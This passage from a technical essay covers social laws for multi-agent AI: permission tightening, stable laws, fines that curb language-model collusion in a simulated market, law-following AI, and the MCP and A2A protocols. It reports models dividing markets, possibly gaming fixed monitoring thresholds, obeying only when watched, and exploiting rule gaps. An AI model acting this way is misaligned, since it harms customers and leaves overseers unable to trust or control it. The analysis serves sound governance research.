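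Gordon reduces the time spent on checking in two ways. She proves that certain kinds of modification always preserve certain kinds of property, so the agents can skip the check after those modifications. For other modifications, she gives methods that re-examine only the affected part of the plan. In her experiments, one of these methods was up to half a billion times faster than a complete check.

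Neither method works for a language model, because it has no small plan in which an engineer can mark what changed, and a new version may behave differently everywhere. A designer can still re-verify the components around the model. If the proof covers only the gate and the tools, it needs rechecking when a tool is added but not when the model is replaced.

For the model itself, developers can only repeat their tests, and they have little time to do so. AISI had taken five months to build Zero Energy, but it tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November, and OpenAI launched the model shortly afterwards. Testers can reuse an old network on a new model, as AISI did, but once a model beats that network every time, they can no longer use it to measure how much stronger the next model is.

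Repeated checks also miss any danger that nobody has specified. Gordon's program would pass a rover that never deletes a file but drives into a crater, unless someone had listed craters as a danger. Anthropic's tests before release had the same weakness, because none of them combined mixed signs of whether the setting was real or simulated with an exercise that had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added such a test, and thinks other gaps probably remain.

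### Tightening permissions

The remaining option is to restrict agents further whenever something unexpected happens. If every action must pass through the gate and the gate works correctly, adding restrictions never allows anything the old policy blocked, whatever the agent can do.

Zhan and colleagues built a program that compares a new policy with the old one. For the door lock, it accepts the new policy only if the old policy already allowed every request the new one allows. For example, it accepts shortening the 30-second limit to 15 seconds, but extending the limit to 120 seconds requires the owner's approval. They asked each of their six model configurations to write two stricter and two looser policies. The models complied every time, even when asked to weaken a safety rule for convenience. The program accepted all 12 stricter policies and rejected all 12 looser ones.

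Tightening a rule takes little work to check, but it gradually reduces the agents' freedom of action. If the resident's phone reports its position every 20 seconds, a lock with the 15-second limit will sometimes refuse a legitimate request because the next report hasn't arrived. Restoring the old limit counts as loosening, so a person has to approve it. A designer who lets a system tighten its own rules automatically therefore needs someone to watch for bans that do more harm than good and to judge whether relaxing them is safe with the models then in use.

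A stricter policy also can't undo what happened before somebody noticed the problem, and it doesn't help when an agent becomes better at something it is still allowed to do. For example, if an agent has permission to negotiate with suppliers by email, replacing its model could make it far more persuasive without changing its permissions.

Finally, the comparison starts from the original policy, so it inherits any omissions. When Zhan and colleagues removed the two conditions about the resident's presence, the gate admitted all 24 requests in which the evidence of presence was out of date or had no valid source. If the owner had forgotten those conditions at the outset, every later policy could have passed the tightening check and still allowed the door to open when nobody was home.

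## Why a strategic agent would obey

A gate can stop an agent from opening a file, but many rules concern how an agent does something it is allowed to do. An agent that sets prices for a firm must be free to raise and lower them, and no single price change shows that it is colluding with a rival. A rule against collusion therefore works only if agents choose to follow it, or if they would lose more than they gain by breaking it.

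In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (1996), Zlotkin and Rosenschein raised this problem as an objection to social laws in general. They pointed out that the theory gives designers full control over the agents, which obey because they were built to, not because they benefit. If all the others obey, "an agent might do better by breaking" the law. At the shared sink, for example, pushing in works best when everyone else is queuing.

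Zlotkin and Rosenschein considered machines built by rival companies. They wanted the rules for these machines to be stable, meaning that no company has an incentive to reprogram its machine to do something else. Stability matters most in open systems, where newcomers keep arriving with new goals. It also saves effort, because a company that knows the published strategy is the best one doesn't have to outguess its competitors.

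### Laws that no agent gains by breaking

In *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, Tennenholtz (1998) applies this standard to social laws. He treats an encounter between two agents as a game in which each has a finite list of strategies, and each pair of strategies gives both agents a payoff. A social law removes some of the strategies. Its usefulness is defined by payoffs instead of focal states. The designer chooses a minimum payoff, and the law is useful if each agent has a permitted strategy that guarantees at least that much while the other agent obeys.

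A useful law is stable if it meets two further conditions. First, no forbidden strategy guarantees an agent more than the law does if the other agent obeys. Second, an agent receives the same payoff from every permitted strategy, so it has no reason to ignore any of them.

Suppose two robots guard neighbouring storerooms, each with a front door and a back door. Every night, each robot either watches one of its own doors or raids its neighbour through one of the neighbour's doors. If neither raids, each gets 1. If only one raids, it gets 2 if the door it chose is unwatched, leaving its neighbour with 0, and it gets 0 if the door is watched. If both raid, both get 0. The table gives one robot's payoffs when its neighbour doesn't raid.

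| Robot's choice | Neighbour watches front | Neighbour watches back |
|---|---|---|
| Watch either of its own doors | 1 | 1 |
| Raid through the front | 0 | 2 |
| Raid through the back | 2 | 0 |

The designer wants each robot to get at least 1. One option is a convention, a law that leaves each agent a single permitted strategy, such as "always watch the front door". This gives each robot 1, but each knows that its neighbour's back door is unwatched and that a raid there would earn 2. Every other convention that gives both robots 1 fails for the same reason.

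Now suppose the law forbids only raiding. The robots still get 1 each, but a raider no longer knows which door is unwatched and may get 0. Raiding guarantees less than obeying, so the law is stable. Tennenholtz used a game with this structure to prove that some encounters have a stable law but no stable convention. The 1995 theory left agents some freedom so that they could reach their goals. Here, that freedom also deters violations, because a robot that may watch either door is harder to rob.

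The example assumes that the robots are cautious, since the definition compares the worst outcome of each strategy. A robot that cares about its average payoff may behave differently. If it expects its neighbour to watch the front door on 60% of nights, a raid through the back earns 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 on average, which is more than obeying earns. Any predictable habit therefore makes the law unstable for such a robot. If the neighbour runs on a publicly available language model, a rival could measure the habit beforehand by running its own copy of the model.

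Tennenholtz defends worst-case reasoning with the example of contractors whom clients pay for the results they can guarantee. That is reasonable for contractors, but an agent told to maximize profit has good reason to consider average outcomes instead.

Some games have no stable law. In one type, the first agent wants to be where the second is, the second wants to be somewhere else, and the payoffs all differ. If the law assigns each agent a place, one agent wants to move. If the law leaves an agent a choice, that agent's payoff depends on what it chooses. Tennenholtz also proves that finding a stable law is NP-complete, as is finding a useful law in the 1995 sense.

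His definition has another gap. It covers only cases where one agent breaks the law while the other obeys, but sometimes neither agent gains by breaking the law alone and both gain by breaking it together.

### How large a fine has to be

Suppose two firms sell the same product, the price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. If they compete, each produces 30 units. The price is then 40, and each firm earns (40 − 10) × 30 = 900. Neither can earn more by changing its output alone. But if both cut their output to 22.5, the price rises to 55 and each earns (55 − 10) × 22.5 = 1,012.5.

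Agents that meet repeatedly and remember what happened can keep up a cartel without exchanging a message. If one firm keeps to 22.5, the other could raise its output to 33.75 and earn about 1,139, which is 126.5 more than by colluding. But if the first firm responds by returning to 30, the other earns 112.5 less in every later round than it would have by colluding, so two such rounds wipe out the gain.

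Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, give a condition for deterring this behaviour:

pS ≥ Δπ

Here p is the probability that the evidence leads to a sanction, S is the firm's expected loss if sanctioned, and Δπ is its gain from colluding in each round. In the example, obeying is strictly better only if the expected penalty exceeds 112.5 a round. The fine must therefore exceed 450 if the regulator catches one case in four, and 1,125 if it catches one in ten. The second figure is more than a colluding firm earns in the round.

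False alarms raise these figures. If the regulator also fines competing firms by mistake in 5% of rounds, colluding increases a firm's risk by only 20 percentage points, from 5% to 25%. The fine must then exceed 112.5 / 0.2 = 562.5.

The designer also has to estimate p for agents that may know how the regulator works. A more capable model might collude in ways that leave less evidence, and a fine that used to be large enough would then be too small. Deterrence therefore depends on assumptions about agents' capabilities, just as a gate does.

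### Fines in a simulated market

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested sanctions on language models in January 2026. In their simulated market, two firms, each run by a model, sell the same two products. Each model decides every round how much of each product to make, up to a total of 100 units. It sees past quantities, prices and profits and keeps notes for itself, but cannot message its rival. Its instructions are to maximize the firm's long-run profit.

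In an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues, models divided this kind of market between them. Each firm took over the product it could make more cheaply and mostly left the other product to its rival, often with a split of about 80 units to 5.

The new experiment compared three regimes. In the first, the models had no rule against collusion. In the second, their prompts included a notice that prohibited collusion, market division and holding back output to raise prices. The notice mentioned possible monitoring, but nobody enforced the rules. In the third, a program monitored the market and punished firms. Both firms also received a notice in every round about their standing and how to improve it.

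The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each played against a copy of itself and against each of the other two, for six configurations. Each regime had 15 runs per configuration, or 90 in total.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues looked for two signs of a divided market, concentration and specialization. They measured concentration by squaring each firm's share of a product and adding the results. An equal split between two firms gives 0.5, a monopoly gives 1, and a split of 80 to 5 gives about 0.89. Specialization is how unevenly a firm spreads its output over the two products. They compared both measures with the levels expected under competition and gave each run a score from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe).

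| | No rule | Written prohibition | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs scoring 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs scoring 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Sanctions cut severe collusion from half the runs to about one in eighteen, and the mean score fell in all six configurations. The written prohibition made no reliable difference. With the prohibition, the mean score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast played itself, but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini.

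The monitoring program used fixed thresholds and no language model. It checked for high concentration, high specialization, large simultaneous changes of output in the same direction, and outputs that stayed unusually close together for several rounds. The program first warned a firm that crossed the thresholds. If the problem continued, it fined the firm 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200, and could eventually suspend it from the market temporarily. Firms that changed their behaviour could regain good standing.

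These sanctions were themselves design-time rules. Before the models decided anything, the system published a file listing every standing a firm could have, every permitted change of standing and the size of every fine. The enforcement program could do only what the file allowed. Like a classical social law, the file was set in advance, but it also specified what happens after a violation. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues chose the settings by testing candidate versions on models, then fixed them and collected new runs. A designer using the system with very different models might have to repeat that work.

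The threat of sanctions alone did not make the firms comply. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines. The first sanction came at about round five on average. The models apparently had to experience enforcement before they changed their behaviour. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that models learn a rule mainly from being punished themselves.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the fines. Firms repeatedly received notices with advice to "diversify across commodities" and feedback on how they were doing. The written prohibition came with no such feedback. Separating the two effects would require a fourth regime with the same notices but no fines.

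A bigger concern is that the score uses the same two measures that trigger the program's sanctions, so firms could lower their score by colluding in another way. The two firms in the earlier example split the market equally whether they produce 30 units each or 22.5, so neither measure would detect their cartel. Total profit fell by 16% under the sanctions, which suggests that the firms didn't switch to an equally profitable method. But Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attribute the fall to both reduced collusion and the fines, and they don't say how much each contributed. They also acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds.

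The result may not carry over to other tasks. In this market, the program could monitor every quantity and price, whereas agents that negotiate by email could reach an agreement it never detects. The fines also reduced profit, which the models were instructed to maximize. An office agent instructed to answer customers has no profit to lose, so a fine would fall on its operator, who would have to change the agent's behaviour by some other means.

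The experiment also provides little evidence about newer models, because the three it used were small, fast models from 2025. A stronger model might work out sooner that collusion no longer pays, or it might find a pattern of output that the thresholds don't catch.

### Paying agents to accept a law

A designer can also pay agents to accept restrictions instead of fining them for violations. But only the agent knows what a restriction costs it, so it can ask for more than that. *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* addresses this with an auction.

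In the paper's example, two agents write data to a shared storage device, and an error occurs if both write at the same time. Forbidding an action to the first agent has a cost of 10, and forbidding one to the second has a cost of 15. The best of the eight laws the paper compares forbids each agent to write while the other is in control. The designer values this law's effects at 90 and its restrictions cost 25 in total, which leaves a profit of 65.

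Suppose the designer paid the agents whatever costs they reported. If the second agent reported 23 instead of its true cost of 15, this law would still be the most profitable of the eight, and the agent would gain 8 by lying. At 24, a law that restricts only the first agent becomes equally profitable. The designer can remove the incentive to lie by paying the second agent 24, the highest cost it could report and still be chosen. Exaggerating to any figure below 24 then leaves the payment unchanged, and reporting more than 24 loses the agent a profit of 24 − 15 = 9.

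The full mechanism extends this idea to agents that give up several actions. To keep payments down, it also treats each restriction as more costly than the agent reported. If costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum, it doubles the reported cost. This changes the cut-off points, but reporting honestly is still each agent's best strategy. The mechanism assumes that every restriction costs a given agent the same amount, and that the designer knows how likely each cost is.

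The most profitable law may not be a useful one in the 1995 sense. Under the law with a profit of 65, an agent in control of the storage can keep it indefinitely, so the other has no guarantee of ever getting it. Another of the eight laws guarantees both agents access, but it adds 16 in value and 25 in cost, so the profit falls to 56. A designer who wants attainability has to give it enough weight in the valuation.

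Honest reporting also doesn't guarantee obedience. The mechanism gives an agent a reason to accept the restrictions, but an agent that can still perform the forbidden actions might take the payment and then break the law.

### Training agents to obey

Fines and payments work by changing what is profitable. *Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article, argues for agents that would refuse to break important laws even when breaking them is profitable. It focuses mainly on high-stakes settings such as government, and contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their employers and break the law whenever doing so serves their employers' interests.

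A henchman may behave well most of the time, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit to avoid being searched. The article compares the henchman to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who cares about the law only as a way to predict what will happen to him. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described the alternative: people who accept rules as a standard for their own conduct. In the notation of the sanction condition, a henchman breaks the law whenever pS is less than the gain. The article calls for agents that would obey even if p were zero.

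The best argument for this approach is that a language model can read a broad prohibition, such as the one against fraud, and apply it to a tool or a form of words that its drafters did not foresee. Earlier proposals for law-abiding machines involved translating a few legal rules into code, so designers had to foresee the situations the rules would apply to. If a model can apply broad prohibitions reliably, the designer no longer needs a complete list of actions. The article's evidence is dated. In one set of tests, GPT-4 applied legal rules correctly 82.2% of the time, while models recalled the right rule only 59.2% of the time. Current models are far more capable, so a lack of legal knowledge is probably not the main obstacle.

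Sanctions also fail in some cases where obedience matters most. The article describes a hypothetical prison warden who unlawfully withholds a prisoner's medicine and permanently damages his eyesight. Under American law, the prisoner can sue a human warden. If the warden is an AI agent, he can't sue it because it isn't a legal person, and the state may be immune. S is then close to zero, no matter how good detection is. An agent that refused to order the medicine withheld would protect the prisoner without any lawsuit.

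The article adds that nobody has to deploy a bad agent, whereas society has to put up with some bad people. It points out that states already grant charters only to corporations with lawful purposes. Agents that reliably obeyed would also reduce the need for surveillance and investigations, which intrude on people's privacy.

It doesn't claim that developers can already build such agents. It accepts that current training methods often fail and that agents will not follow the law by default. For the highest-stakes uses, it proposes that an agent must pass an evaluation of how well it follows the law before anyone may deploy it.

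The written prohibition's failure in the market experiment is weak evidence against this view. The experiment tested a notice in a prompt, whereas the article argues that developers should build obedience into the agent itself. The notice also included an instruction for each firm to maximize its own profit, so a model that divided the market was following one part of the text while breaking another.

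Better evidence would come from tests in which the agent would gain by breaking the law and has good reason to believe nobody will find out. Testers could compare its behaviour with how it acts in the same situation under obvious monitoring. Unlike a law-following agent, a henchman would break the law more often when unobserved. The tests should include laws that played no part in the agent's training and direct orders from its employer to do something illegal. Testers should also check separately whether the agent knows the act is illegal, because an agent that misunderstands a law needs a different remedy from one that ignores it.

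Even a perfect test result would leave some doubt. If an agent obeys in all 300 independent tests, testers can be 95% confident that it would break the law in fewer than about 1% of similar cases. At a rate of 1%, agents making a million such decisions would break the law about 10,000 times. The 1% estimate assumes that the agent can't distinguish the tests from real use.

An agent that passed all these tests could still cause trouble by obeying only the letter of the law. *Law-Following AI* acknowledges that law-following agents would have strong incentives to look for and exploit gaps in the law before legislators could close them. Claude Opus 4.5 did something similar when it upgraded a basic economy ticket so that it could change the flights. More capable agents are likely to find more of these gaps.

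The article considers having agents follow their prediction of how a court would rule, which would exclude many far-fetched readings of the law. But an agent must not count its ability to bribe a judge or hide evidence as a reason to expect a favourable ruling, and some legal questions are unlikely ever to reach a court. Someone would also have to determine whether the agent was interpreting the law in good faith or making excuses for what it wanted to do.

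Most rules for agents are not laws in this sense. No court has ruled on what "always respect user privacy" means in an office agent's instructions, or on which of two agents should give way when both need the same folder. If the agents belong to different companies, each may faithfully follow its own reading of such a rule and still interfere with the other.

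## Agent protocols as partial social laws

An agent protocol is a shared standard for the form of the messages agents exchange. Agents from different companies can agree on such a standard even if they never agree on what "respect user privacy" means. A protocol resembles a social law in that designers write it before the agents run, it applies to every agent that uses it, and it rules out certain actions. However, it governs only how agents communicate and leaves most of their behavior unrestricted.

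### What MCP and A2A standardize

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to its tools, while Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to each other. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and then donated it to the Linux Foundation. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), A2A's first stable specification, version 1.0, came out in March 2026. In August 2026, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body within the Linux Foundation that also hosts MCP. More than 150 organizations support A2A, and some already use it in products. Huawei's phone assistant, for example, uses it to hand long tasks to agents inside apps.

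Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out the current rules for MCP tools. A server that offers tools must list them on request. Each entry has a name, a prose description and an input schema, which formally describes the arguments the tool accepts. A weather tool might require one argument, a piece of text called "location". If an agent requests a tool that isn't on the list, or sends a malformed request, the server returns an error. The server must also validate the arguments, so it can reject a departure date in the past. The list may change over time, but a server must not change it as a side effect of an agent's earlier requests.

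Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a two-part guide for developers, reduces A2A to four objects:

- An agent card describes an agent's skills, how to reach it and how to log in.
- A task is a unit of work that one agent does for another.
- A message consists of parts, each containing text, a file, a link or structured data.
- An artifact is whatever the task produces, such as a report.

A task is always in one of nine states. It starts as submitted or working. It may pause because the agent needs more input or needs authorization. It ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, and after that nobody can restart it. The ninth state, "unspecified", is a placeholder.

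### Mapping A2A onto the 1995 definition

A2A contains constraints of the classical kind, which pair a forbidden action with a condition. For example, it forbids canceling a task or sending it a message after the task has ended. An agent that receives either request must return a named error.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines a small set of actions, with eleven operations such as sending a message, cancelling a task and listing tasks. It also defines nine task states, so a designer could check every combination of operation and state by hand, since there are at most 99. An A2A agent returns an error for any operation it doesn't support, whereas the 1995 model permits whatever the law doesn't mention. Agents can agree on extensions that add operations, but a designer can see these additions because agents declare them on their cards.

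A2A also drops Shoham and Tennenholtz's simplifying assumption that all agents have the same hardware. Ghumare explains that an A2A agent cannot see the other agent's model, tools, memory or plans. It sees only the card, the task's identifier and the states the task passes through. A supplier can therefore replace its model without changing the rules its customers rely on.

Enforcement is less centralized than with most gates, because each agent's software checks what the other agent sends. Developers mostly get these checks from shared software kits. Ghumare notes that the kit for the previous version tolerated some badly ordered replies, such as a status update for a task that didn't exist yet, but the new kit raises an error. A developer can still write a server that ignores the rules, and if the agent at the other end ignores them too, no third party enforces them.

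The transition function has only a partial counterpart in these protocols. A2A defines how a task may change state, but not how the work affects the rest of the world. MCP servers can label a tool as read-only or destructive. In a March 2026 post, Model Context Protocol (2026) calls these labels hints and warns that a server could label a tool read-only and still delete the user's files. An agent's software must therefore treat the labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and the post recommends network controls or sandboxing where a guarantee is needed. One example tool in the MCP specification runs any database query the agent writes, so even an accurate description does not determine what the tool will do.

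Focal states have no counterpart in these protocols. An agent that submits a task has no guarantee that it will be completed, since the other agent may reject it, fail or keep working indefinitely. An attempt to cancel the task may also fail.

Like the two cars at the junction, two agents can block each other without breaking a rule. Suppose each handles one task at a time. The first gives the second a task and waits for the result. To finish it, the second needs something from the first, so it sends the first a task and waits too. By default, a request in A2A returns only when the task ends or pauses, so neither agent can continue until one stops waiting.

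### Ordering fish through A2A

*Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) describes a restaurant manager's agent that contacts suppliers' agents because the restaurant urgently needs an ingredient. Suppose it needs 20 kilos of salmon by four o'clock.

The manager's agent uses MCP to check the stock system, then reads a supplier's card and requests a quote. The supplier's agent opens a task. It finds that the salmon has sold out, so it pauses the task and offers trout instead. The manager's agent accepts, but the price is above its spending limit, so it asks the manager to approve the purchase. Once the order is placed, the supplier's agent marks the task completed and attaches a confirmation.

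| Step | What A2A excludes | What A2A leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the card | Using optional features the card doesn't declare | Claiming skills the supplier's agent doesn't have |
| Requesting a quote | Logging in with invalid credentials; continuing a task that doesn't exist | Asking for anything; quoting any price |
| Substituting trout | Attaching the reply to a task from a different conversation | Lying about the salmon to get rid of the trout |
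| Approving the price | Treating the pause for approval as approval | Approving a bad deal |
| After completion | Cancelling, restarting or adding to the task | Delivering late or not at all |

Most of the exclusions concern bookkeeping, but they are still useful. If the restaurant decides after completion that it needs 25 kilos, its agent has to open a new task in the same conversation. A2A Protocol's *Life of a Task* explains that this ties each result to one identifiable request. It prevents either side from quietly adding to a completed order.

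The second part of *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that an agent must not treat the pause as permission, and that permission given during one pause doesn't automatically cover later requests. This approval rule is harder to enforce than the others because the other side's software can't tell from the messages whether an agent waited for permission before acting inside its own systems.

Additional protocols can exclude more. Jones and Blount add two to the restaurant's order. UCP structures the checkout, and AP2 provides verifiable proof that somebody authorized the purchase. More than 60 organizations in payments and finance support AP2, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). AP2's proof lets a supplier reject an order that nobody authorized, but it doesn't help the restaurant if the supplier overcharges.

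### Price-fixing in valid messages

Suppose one supplier's agent sends another the message "Let's both quote at least €24 a kilo this week," and the other replies "Agreed." Both messages are valid in A2A because each has an identifier, a sender's role and one text part, and the specification doesn't limit what the text may propose. The restaurant's agent then receives two quotes of €24 in separate tasks, and they look the same as quotes from suppliers who happen to have similar costs.

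A2A doesn't define who belongs to a market, so a market operator that wanted to stop suppliers' agents from contacting each other would have to keep its own list of suppliers and block messages between them at a gateway. The suppliers could still communicate by ordinary email or through a shared spreadsheet, or collude without exchanging any messages. The operator would therefore need sanctions to deter the collusion that the gateway can't block.

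Communication between honest agents also fails when they interpret valid messages differently. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu et al., 2026) compares 18 agent protocols on three levels: delivering messages, giving them a common structure and making sure both sides interpret them the same way. Most protocols handle the first two increasingly well but do little about the third. MCP and A2A, for instance, can check that a message is well-formed, but not that both agents take it to mean the same thing. In the paper's example, an agent is asked to book a flight to Springfield. A human travel agent would ask which Springfield, but the protocols don't require an AI agent to ask.

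A2A does have a task state for requesting more input, and recommends using it when a request is ambiguous, but an agent can only ask if it notices the ambiguity. If the supplier's agent reads "20 salmon" as twenty whole fish and sees nothing odd about it, the task completes normally and the restaurant gets far too much fish.

Older protocols also tried to specify meaning. Yuan and colleagues describe two, KQML and FIPA-ACL, which gave each type of message a formal meaning in terms of the agents' beliefs and intentions. Both depended on hand-built vocabularies and proved too rigid for open settings. MCP and A2A are much easier to adopt, partly because they leave much of the meaning to the language models.

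### Earlier systems that governed the exchange

Long before MCP, researchers were putting rules on the exchange between agents instead of inside the agents. Around 2000, Marc Esteva, Carles Sierra and their colleagues developed electronic institutions, in which software agents interact according to rules like those of a human institution. A classic example is a fish auction. Each agent takes a role, such as buyer or auctioneer, and the institution divides the activity into scenes, such as registration, bidding and payment. The rules of each scene specify which role may send which message and when, and other rules govern how agents move between scenes. For example, a buyer who wins a box of fish may have to pay before leaving. An intermediary program attached to each agent passes on only the messages the rules allow.

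The computer scientist Naftaly Minsky developed a related approach called law-governed interaction. Each agent sends and receives messages through a controller, which keeps a small record about that agent. All the controllers in a group apply the same law. For example, a law might give every purchasing agent a weekly budget. When an agent sends an order, its controller subtracts the price from the remaining budget, or blocks the order if too little is left. The controller needs only its own record to do this, so the group doesn't need a central supervisor. The controller can also enforce the law regardless of how the agent was programmed.

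Like A2A, both approaches leave the agent's internals unspecified, but they differ from it in who checks compliance. Two A2A agents can agree to disregard a rule, because each relies on the other to object. In Minsky's scheme, the controllers would still apply the law. The rules can also cover a whole group and its history, whereas A2A's rules mostly concern one task between two agents. Neither approach can stop agents from communicating outside the system, so both need complete mediation, as any other gate does.

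Some of this machinery is returning in agentgateway, a project also hosted by the Agentic AI Foundation, which sits between agents and the systems they use and applies policies to the traffic. MCP's July 2026 release makes this easier. Each request sent over the web now carries its type and the name of the tool in a header, so a gateway can authorize the call without opening the message (Model Context Protocol, 2026). But the tool's name alone doesn't distinguish a database query that reads a record from one that deletes it. The release also removed sessions, which linked a series of requests, so a gateway or server must keep its own record to enforce a rule that depends on earlier requests.

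### A scorecard for governance

In *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (June 2026), Kang and Diponegoro gave a much harsher assessment. They scored five protocols on six requirements for governing a community of agents: membership, deliberation, voting, preserving dissent, referring decisions to humans, and audit. A protocol earned two points for each requirement it fully supported and one for each it partially supported, and none scored more than 2 out of a possible 12.

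Besides MCP and A2A, they covered ACP, an IBM protocol for structured messages and negotiation; ANP, which routes messages between agents; and ERC-8004, a draft standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on the Ethereum blockchain. The table shows each protocol's total score and its points for the two requirements that matter most to a social law.

| Protocol | Total (out of 12) | Membership (out of 2) | Audit (out of 2) |
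|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A2A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ACP | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| ANP | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ERC-8004 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Kang and Diponegoro drew their requirements partly from parliamentary procedure and theories of collective decision-making. In their main example, five agents must decide together whether a proposed computer system meets compliance requirements. Voting and a record of minority opinions make sense for such a committee, but a social law is more like a traffic rule. Drivers can all keep to the right without voting on it, and recording the views of those who preferred the left wouldn't make the rule work better. People may well want to vote on which law to adopt, but the designer can hold that vote before the agents start.

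Membership matters more, because the classical guarantee depends on which agents take part and on all of them obeying the law. A2A scored one point for membership because agents publish cards and can appear in directories, but it has no procedure for admitting or removing agents.

Whether a social law needs audit depends on how it is enforced. A gate that blocks every attempt to cancel a completed task needs only the task's current state. A fine requires evidence of the violation, and a rule about earlier actions requires a record that an agent can't alter. ERC-8004 has the highest combined score on membership and audit, with two points out of four, so the protocols do poorly even on the features a social law is most likely to need.

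Some individual scores are debatable. A2A received no points for referring decisions to humans, but it has a task state that pauses work until someone authorizes it, and an agent can pass the request up to the agent that assigned its task, and so on until it reaches a person. That seems to deserve partial credit under Kang and Diponegoro's own criteria. MCP earned its point for audit partly because of its sessions, which the July release removed. ACP had merged into A2A in August 2025, ten months before the analysis. None of these problems would change a protocol's total by more than a point.

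A more serious problem is that the scorecard doesn't measure whether agents can pursue their goals without obstructing one another. Kang and Diponegoro treat resource allocation as an outcome of governance and don't score it. A protocol could therefore get all 12 points and still let two agents wait for each other indefinitely. A2A would also get no points for its constraints on task states, the part of the protocol that most resembles a social law.

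Kang and Diponegoro note that A2A's extensions could supply all six requirements but that nobody had proposed such an extension. Extensions could also add rules for a particular kind of exchange, such as an auction. If an agent declares an extension as required, the other party must support it before the two can interact.

### Five sets of trading rules

How much such rules would achieve depends on how strongly they influence language models. *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested this in a simulated market where four buyers and four sellers could each trade one unit per round. The item was worth 100, 90, 70 and 50 to the buyers and cost the sellers 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best possible outcome is three trades, which create a total gain, or surplus, of (100 − 30) + (90 − 45) + (70 − 65) = 120.

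Chupilkin kept the values, costs and basic instructions the same and changed only the rules of exchange:

- In a call market, everyone submits a sealed offer, and a program matches the highest bids with the lowest asking prices.
- In a continuous double auction, agents arrive one at a time and can accept an existing offer, post a new one or pass.
- In a posted-offer market, sellers set prices and each buyer chooses one or passes.
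- In a posted-bid market, buyers set prices and each seller chooses one or passes.
- In bilateral bargaining, the program pairs buyers and sellers at random, and a pair trades if the buyer's single bid is at least as high as the seller's single asking price.

The models were GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each played ten markets of five rounds under each set of rules, for 1,000 rounds in total. The table shows how much of the possible surplus the agents achieved.

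| Rules | Average | Worst model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 88.6% | Claude Sonnet, 63.8% | Gemini, 100% |
| Continuous double auction | 71.5% | Gemini, 35.2% | GPT-5, 89.1% |
| Posted offers | 66.5% | Claude Sonnet, 54.8% | GPT-5, 74.8% |
| Posted bids | 66.2% | Claude Sonnet, 51.1% | GPT-5, 85.8% |
| Bilateral bargaining | 56.4% | Claude Sonnet, 33.2% | Gemini, 81.0% |

The average differs by 32 percentage points between the best and worst sets of rules. When we average each model's results over all five sets, GPT-5 comes first with 81% and Claude Sonnet last with 57%, a difference of 24 points. In this market, the choice of rules therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of model.

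The rules also determined who benefited. Most of the surplus went to the side that did not set prices, which a designer might not expect. Buyers received 83.7% of the surplus when sellers set prices, but only 14.3% when buyers set them. The side that set prices tended to make generous offers, perhaps to be sure of a trade.

Random pairing causes some of the loss under bilateral bargaining, regardless of the model. Even if every agent offered exactly its value or cost, the average surplus would be only 101.25, or 84% of the maximum, because random pairing often matches the wrong agents. Gemini's 81% is close to that limit. The call market avoids this loss because the program matches buyers with sellers. Ordinary A2A is closer to bilateral bargaining, since each task connects two agents, although a buyer's agent can ask several suppliers for quotes before choosing one.

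The call market could achieve 100% of the surplus and still fail the attainability test if a designer wanted every agent to be able to trade eventually. The buyer with a value of 50 and the seller with a cost of 85 never trade in the outcome that maximizes surplus.

The experiment is small and used models from 2025. A program ran the market and accepted only permitted offers, so the agents couldn't break the rules or message one another. The results therefore show what rules can achieve when agents can't get around them, but not whether suppliers' agents would fix prices in a call market.

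No single set of rules suited every model. Claude Sonnet had its best result in the continuous double auction, with 81.4% of the surplus, while Gemini had its worst, with 35.2%. An operator who chose that auction for Claude Sonnet and later switched to Gemini could lose more than half the surplus, even if every agent still followed the rules.

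## What the classical theory still contributes

A2A has no counterpart to focal states, so two agents can follow it exactly and still wait for each other forever. Two companies that exchange a few messages a week can probably tolerate such deadlocks, but agents that work on the same material all day cannot. The classical theory can still help these agents if they access the material through a narrow interface.

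### Five agents and one file

Suppose five language-model agents maintain a company's price list, stored as a single text file. They access it through an interface with four operations: take the lock, write, release the lock and wait. Only one agent can hold the lock at a time. An agent that takes it receives the current text, and a write replaces the whole text at once.

As far as the law is concerned, the system has six states, because either one of the five agents holds the lock or nobody does. In the notation of 1995, a simple law has two constraints:

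- (write, I do not hold the lock)
- (take, somebody holds the lock)

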